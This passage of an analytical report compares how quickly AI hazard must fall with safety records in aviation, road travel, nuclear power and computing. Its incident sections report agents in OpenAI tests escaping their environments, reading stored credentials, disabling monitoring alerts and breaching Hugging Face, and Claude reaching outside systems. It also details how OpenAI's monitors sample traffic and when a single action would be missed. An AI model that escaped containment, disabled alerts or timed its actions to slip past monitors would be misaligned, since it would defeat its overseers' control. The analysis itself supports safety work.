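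A barrier of fixed strength can therefore let through a growing share of attempts as agents improve. In the accounting identity, the residual share q rises even though nobody has removed a safeguard. The loss of old safety knowledge in Gan's model has the same effect, but much more slowly. It is impossible to say how much of the rise came from greater capability, because many agents were trying at once and left each other instructions.

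OpenAI found that agents' attempts to probe their surroundings became more common during part of the research model's training, because the training had rewarded some successful attempts. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, so a simple count would have missed the sharp rise in serious ones, such as those that shared data.

OpenAI also identified unsolved tasks as a cause, one that it can partly remove. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If escapes followed the same pattern, removing the unsolved tasks would cut them by 93%, or 3.8 halvings. This one-time reduction would cover 13 months of the base case. However, it would also remove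 the tasks that developers most need for measuring stronger models, and OpenAI says it cannot make every task in its large training runs solvable as intended.

By November 2026, OpenAI had stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company no longer relies on a sandbox alone and now combines restricted software environments with separate virtual machines and a network boundary around the whole cluster. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Such layers multiply their protection if they fail independently. In July they did not fail independently, because agents could reach the internet through a shared service inside the boundary.

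### Missing safeguards inside companies

The public versions of OpenAI's models had protections that the agents in the July test lacked. OpenAI acknowledges that its research work often runs without the safeguards it uses for customers. For this test it deliberately switched off its cyber filters, which would have hidden the models' full abilities. It had no such reason to leave the agents unmonitored, but The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default. Anthropic also had real-time monitoring, but nobody enabled it for the tests in which Claude reached outside systems because of a misunderstanding with its partner.

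In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI estimated how much the missing protections matter by giving models the instructions and supporting software from its coding product. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level under the simpler research setup, a reduction of at least 6.6 halvings, or almost two years of the base case. However, OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and instructions to behave well might be less effective on a model with settled aims of its own.

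A small amount of unprotected internal use can account for much of the total hazard. Suppose that one agent in 100 runs without these protections and is 100 times as dangerous as each of the others. That 1% of agents then carries about half of the total hazard. Even perfect safeguards for customers would therefore halve the hazard only once, while the base case requires a halving every 3.4 months. Unprotected internal use is again the slowest-improving route, and outside testers who examine only the released product would never see it.

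Companies test and use their strongest models internally before release, when they know least about them. If capability doubles every 4 months and a company uses a model internally for 2 months before releasing it, its strongest internal model is about 1.4 times as capable as its strongest public one. With e = 1, hazard per unprotected agent is also about 1.4 times as high.

### How quickly monitoring improved

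OpenAI published its response, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, on 29 October 2026. The company replayed the recorded activity from July with its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

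In a similar live case in September, a model in training got onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. In the base case, an 11-day delay postpones a rise of about 6% in unprotected hazard.

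Detection took 11 days in July and at most 15 minutes in September, about a thousandfold improvement. OpenAI already had a monitoring system in March, and most of the gain came from applying such monitoring to tests that had none. The formula gives a halving time of roughly 6 days, but this reflects a one-time change rather than a trend.

By 26 August, five weeks after it discovered the breach, OpenAI said its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. In the base case, unprotected hazard grows by only about 23% in five weeks. So a company can extend a known safeguard much faster than hazard grows, at least when it has been publicly embarrassed and gives the problem its full attention.

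The replay is weaker evidence than the live case. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also studied exactly what the July agents did before it improved the system, so the monitors were tested on a known problem. The September model was a fairer test, but one detection in one known escape is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 5%. If the monitors had missed another escape, OpenAI might not know about it.

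OpenAI's monitoring starts with probes, which are classifiers that take little compute and look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A language model reviews whatever the probes flag, and a more thorough agent investigates suspicious cases and can alert a person. Because the probes might miss an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. If the probes miss a kind of misbehaviour completely, it has to happen 14 times before the sample has an even chance of including at least one case. The sample would almost certainly include activity from a swarm of 700 agents, but probably not from a single agent that acted once.

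The system now covers all training by trial and error and all evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal use of OpenAI's coding product. Wider coverage reduces the residual share, but how much it helps depends on how well the monitors can read each new model. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable. If monitors caught 98% of escapes by one model and 96% by the next, the share they missed would double even though the system had not changed.

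### Detection has to beat the attack

A faster alert helps only if staff can stop the agents before they do harm. In the July case, about 30 hours passed between the first escape and the breach, so an alert after 30 minutes would have left plenty of time. Stronger agents will presumably need less time. If the time from escape to breach halved every 4 months while detection still took 30 minutes, then after about two years the breach would come before the alert.

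| Time to contain the agents after an alert | How long the July margin lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17 months |
| 6 hours | 9 months |
| 1 day | less than 6 weeks |

In September a person started reviewing the alert within minutes, but containing a swarm can take much longer. In July, OpenAI did not begin containment until the day after the alert, and it was still shutting down related models more than a week later. Cutting detection time from 15 minutes to 5 would add almost nothing to this margin. Automatic shutdown would add much more if agents could not disable it the way some disabled monitoring alerts.

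Like the headroom under a risk ceiling, this margin can hide a lack of progress until the margin runs out. A useful measure would be the share of surprise drills in which staff contain an agent before it reaches a simulated outside target. If developers gave each new model the same drill, the failure rate would approximate a residual share, and its halving time would be a meaningful measure of progress.

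### Protecting model weights

A company cannot monitor a stolen copy of its model that a thief runs elsewhere. The main target for theft is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. In 2024, RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for protecting weights, each defined by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

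| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels are ranks, so a move from 2 to 4 does not mean that security has doubled. To calculate a halving time, an analyst would need independent audits of the same company at several dates and an estimate of how likely theft is at each level. If each step up cut the chance of theft tenfold, a company would have to rise one level every 11 months to meet the base case. A company that started at level 2 would reach level 5, the top of the scale, after almost three years, and the scale could not measure any further improvement.

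A company can also become less secure while its rating stays the same. If AI gives a criminal group the skills of a state agency, level 3 security no longer stops all criminals. RAND's scale defines levels by the attackers they should stop, so a company must keep improving its defences to stay at the same level.

Agents that start inside a company's network are in much the same position as insiders, whom level 3 is meant to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of part of its research infrastructure and read 956 stored passwords and keys, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and removed the original copies. This makes theft harder, but OpenAI did it only in response to the breach, and it would have been just as useful a month earlier.

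## How fast safety improved in other technologies

AI companies have kept safety records for only a few years. Records for airlines, roads and nuclear reactors go back decades and give some idea of how quickly a large technology can become safer and how long the improvement can last.

### Commercial aviation

According to MIT News' *Study*, Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra found that an air passenger's chance of being killed per boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell 39-fold in about 47 years, halving every 9 years on average. Between successive periods, the halving time ranged from about 6 to 13 years, with no lasting slowdown.

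Traffic grew at the same time, from 310 million passengers in 1970 to 4.56 billion in 2019 according to IndexMundi's *World*, a doubling every 13 years. A risk of one in 350,000 with 1970's traffic means about 890 deaths a year, and one in 13.7 million with 2019's traffic means about 330. Safety improved faster than traffic grew, so total deaths fell, but they halved only about every three decades.

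The trend toward safer flying is visible only over long periods. In Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*, Willie Walsh, head of the airlines' trade association IATA, says that fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. At that pace, the accident rate halves every 13 years. Year-to-year changes can be misleading because a few crashes have a large effect. IATA (2026) reports that the fatality risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, a pace that would double the risk every 8 months, but two crashes caused over 77% of the deaths on board in 2025. The five-year average was 0.12. Many of the AI trends in earlier sections cover less than a year and could mislead in the same way.

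### Road travel

US road deaths fell from 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. The death rate therefore halved every 21 years on average. But driving grew faster than the death rate fell. By federal estimates, Americans drove about 21 times as far in 1997 as in 1925, so annual deaths roughly doubled, from about 22,000 to 42,000.

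The CDC dates systematic efforts to make driving safer to the 1960s. The rate fell from 5.1 in 1960 to 1.5 in 2000, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. That is a halving time of 23 years, about the same as over the longer period. Federal regulation did not visibly speed up the decline, though it may have prevented a slowdown as the easiest improvements ran out.

Progress can also stop for years. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives rates of 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. The decline since 2021 implies a halving time of 12 years, but the rate in 2025 was no better than in 2014. Annual deaths rose from 32,744 in 2014 to an estimated 36,640 in 2025.

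### Nuclear power

Reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to measure the risk by counting them. Instead, engineers estimate the yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's core, called the core-damage frequency, from how often equipment fails and how often events occur that could start an accident. Because it is calculated this way, core-damage frequency resembles an estimate of catastrophic AI hazard more closely than a count of road deaths does.

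The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports that the average core-damage frequency of US reactors has fallen tenfold since the early 1990s, which is a halving time of 8 years over about 27 years. Part of the fall came from better risk models rather than safer reactors. The Institute, an industry body, also made a comparison that used the same models throughout and changed only the data on equipment and triggering events. The average improvement across six plant types was then 4.3-fold, a halving time of 13 years. That comparison left out changes to hardware and procedures, so the real improvement may be larger.

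With the newer data, the average rate of core damage for the six types is about 1.1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have core damage about once every 900 years on average.

The regulator is more cautious. In *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*, Thaggard agrees that the average has fallen a lot, but notes that it covers only accidents that begin inside the plant. External events such as earthquakes can add significantly to the risk. The Institute claims that every performance indicator has improved over 20 years, but Thaggard's office found no clear trend in 32 of 51 safety measures.

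Thaggard also finds that gains since 2000 have been smaller than in the decade before. Unplanned reactor shutdowns follow this pattern, falling from 285 in 1988 to 92 in 2000 and 44 in 2018, according to the Institute's chart. The number halved about every 7 years until 2000 and about every 17 years after that. Reactors have supplied about 20% of US electricity for two decades, so safety improvements had little growth in nuclear power to offset.

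| Record | Risk per use halved every | Activity doubled every | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline deaths, 1968–1977 to 2018–2022 | 9 years | 13 years | halved about every 30 years |
| US road deaths, 1925 to 1997 | 21 years | 16 years | doubled in about 70 years |
| US reactor core damage, early 1990s to 2020 | 8 to 13 years | little growth | halved every 8 to 13 years |

Under the falling ceiling, the yearly hazard has to halve every 2 years. The fastest halving of total risk in the table took four times as long. The base case's halving time of 3.4 months isn't comparable with the table because it applies to the residual share, which can't be calculated for a modern airliner when nobody knows how dangerous one would be without its safety equipment.

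These industries may have improved slowly partly because they grew slowly. Airlines cut deaths per boarding about 2.7-fold for each doubling of traffic, while the base case requires a 2.2-fold cut in the residual share for each doubling of capability. If safety improves with experience rather than with time, aviation's record is encouraging.

### What experience alone can achieve

Engineers have studied how safety improves with experience since at least 1964. In that year, NIST recounts, J. T. Duane plotted the average time between failures for systems that engineers were testing and repairing. On logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. In the 1970s, Larry Crow gave this pattern, known as reliability growth, a statistical basis. If E is accumulated experience, such as hours of operation, the total number of failures so far is

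F = k × E^(1 − r)

The constant k sets the units, and r measures how fast people learn. The failure rate, in failures per additional hour, is the slope of this curve, (1 − r) × k × E^(−r). With r = 0.28, each doubling of experience cuts the failure rate by about 18%.

Suppose that use grows exponentially at rate n. Accumulated experience then also grows at rate n in the long run, so failures per use fall at rate r·n. But the number of uses per year grows at n, so failures per year grow at

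n − r·n = (1 − r)·n

If r is below 1, total failures keep rising. Measured values of r are usually between 0.2 and 0.6, and one of Crow's data sets, with 56 failures, gives 0.28. The next table assumes that use doubles every 12 months.

| r | Failures per use halve every | Failures per year double every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 months | 15 months |
| 0.28 | 43 months | 17 months |
| 0.6 | 20 months | 30 months |

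In this model r cannot exceed 1, because the number of past failures cannot go down. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* describes the ideal case, in which every fault is correctable, appears early, and never recurs after engineers remove it. The average failure rate to date then falls in proportion to 1/E, so r = 1. In any less perfect case, total failures keep growing despite learning from experience.

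If use doubles every year, hazard per use must halve every 8 months to stay under the falling ceiling. Even with learning at r = 0.28, redesign and research would still have to halve hazard per use every 10 months. Both figures assume that each use would otherwise be no more dangerous than before, which is unlikely if capability is growing.

Aviation's death risk fell about 1.4 times as fast as traffic grew. That is faster than this model allows, so something other than accumulated flying must have contributed. MIT News reports that Barnett credits extensive training, rigorous work by US aviation agencies, and new technology such as collision avoidance systems. A reactor fleet of constant size that doubles its total experience in 10 years needs another 20 years to double it again, which may help explain why reactor safety has improved more slowly since 2000.

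Failure rates also tend to fall quickly at first and then stay constant for a long time, because the remaining faults are rare or impossible to correct. The faults that cause catastrophic failures would probably be among the rare ones. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains that a major redesign can start the process over by adding new faults, which is why engineers test again after each fix. Each new generation of AI models is a major redesign, so developers may lose some of what they learned from the previous one.

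### Error correction in computers

Computers are the best example of a technology whose error rate fell as fast as its use grew. Early electronic computers did a few thousand additions a second and broke down every day or two. A laptop does billions of operations a second and can run for weeks without a visible error. If operations per second have grown a millionfold in 80 years, errors per operation must have halved at least every 4 years. That rate of improvement is more than twice as fast as aviation's, but half as fast as the ceiling requires total hazard to fall.

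Much of this came from better components, but error correction made a further reduction possible. Suppose a memory stores three copies of each bit and uses the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 million. The two extra copies take 67% more storage but cut errors 300-fold, which is more than eight halvings. If the number of operations doubled every year, total errors would stay below their original level for eight years. Real error-correcting codes need much less extra storage than full copies do.

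Error correction works well because engineers know exactly what can go wrong: a bit has the wrong value. A machine can test for this almost instantly by comparing copies. The copies also have to fail independently. If a power surge corrupts all of them once in every 100,000 checks, the error rate is 13 in a million with three copies and 10 in a million with five, so the two extra copies cut errors by only 23%.

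AI systems rarely meet these conditions. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a model might misbehave, and finding a harmful act hidden in a long piece of work can take nearly as much effort as doing the work. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that nearly every copy makes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding that when models attempted METR's tasks repeatedly, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

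Some AI work is easier to check. A computer can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, so mathematicians can trust a proof that passes even if the model that wrote it is unreliable. But no comparable check can show that an agent with access to a company's network has done nothing harmful.

### Do ordinary errors fall as AI improves?

Ordinary AI errors may fall quickly without any special safety work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple rule fits METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, where a minute of work is what a person would do in that time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

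2^(−t/T)

where T is its 50% time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

Under this rule, errors per minute of work halve whenever the time horizon doubles. At METR's recent pace, they would halve every 4.2 months, close to the 3.4 months in the base case. If AI catastrophes were ordinary mistakes, growing capability would provide most of the required improvement.

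However, people give more capable agents longer tasks. An agent with a one-hour horizon fails half of its one-hour tasks, and one with an eight-hour horizon fails half of its eight-hour tasks. Errors per hour fall eightfold, but the share of failed tasks stays the same, and each failure may involve more money or more important systems.

The assumption of a constant failure rate was probably too simple. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that let the rate change during a task and found that, for every model, it fell as the task went on. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. In Hamilton's curve, the chance of success is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s grows in proportion to the time horizon and k is about 0.6 for most AI models. On short tasks the chance of failure is about (t/s)^k, so doubling the horizon cuts failures by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, instead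 of 2. If the horizon still doubled every 4.2 months, failures would halve every 7 months, half as fast as the base case requires.

Zhao argues that METR's curve cannot show whether an agent becomes more reliable during a task. If half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, an agent's failure rate could be constant within each task but higher on the hard ones. Most failures on short tasks would then come from the hard half. The agent would fail nearly all the long hard tasks, so the success rate on long tasks would depend on the easy ones and fall more slowly with length. The combined curve would look as if the agent improves as it works, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task.

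Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. Zhao's analysis of five frontier models in METR's older data suggests that their failure rate does not fall during a task, though this depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. In the newer data, whether it falls depends on how METR obtained the human task times. The 7-month estimate does not depend on the answer, because it uses only the overall share of tasks that fail.

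It does depend on which curve fits short tasks, which is very uncertain. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve predicts that the tasks a model can complete 99% of the time are one-twentieth as long as METR's curve predicts, and the data do not show which is right. Preventing a catastrophe would require reliability far above 99%, where there is even less evidence.

Fewer errors also make deliberate harm more likely to succeed. Ord's original rule describes how reliably an agent completes a task, whatever the task is for. Under this rule, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 6% chance of completing an attack that would take a person eight hours, and an agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance. The longer horizon cuts ordinary errors per hour to a quarter but makes the attack eight times as likely to succeed. A misaligned agent would also make fewer mistakes when it tries to avoid a monitor.

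### How well the comparison holds

Airlines and car makers could learn from accidents because everyone else survived them. After the Air India crash that killed 241 people on board in 2025, investigators could look for the cause while other airlines kept flying. Nobody could use the lessons of a permanent loss of control over AI, so developers have to learn from near misses such as the Hugging Face breach. US nuclear engineers similarly study events that could have led to core damage. They have made progress since the early 1990s without a core-damage accident at a US reactor, so their record may be the most relevant of the three.

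Slow growth also gave these industries time to learn. If an accident investigation takes a year, air traffic grows by about 6% in that time. In the base case, AI capability grows eightfold in a year, so the findings of a year-long AI accident investigation may describe systems that are already obsolete.

Most of the dangers these industries reduced, such as ice on a wing, do not adapt to countermeasures, whereas an attacker who finds one jailbreak blocked will try another. Barnett's aviation figures include deliberate attacks as well as accidents, so their long decline is some evidence that an industry can become safer while people are trying to attack it, though reducing accidents could account for much of the improvement.

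Safety improvements also spread unevenly. According to MIT News, the death risk per boarding in 2018–2022 was 36.5 times as high in the group of countries with the weakest aviation records as in the safest group. To fall by that much, the risk would have to halve more than five times, which would take about 47 years at the worldwide pace. AI developers already differ by even more in how well their models resist jailbreaks.

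The strongest reason to expect faster progress in AI is that developers can update software quickly. If a new safety device is fitted only to new cars, and every car lasts 15 years, the full benefit takes 15 years to arrive. An AI developer can add a filter for all of its users in a day, though not for people who have downloaded an open-weight model. Fast updates remove a delay that probably slowed every safety improvement in transport. But developers still need time to discover a failure and fix it, and a faulty update also reaches every user in a day.
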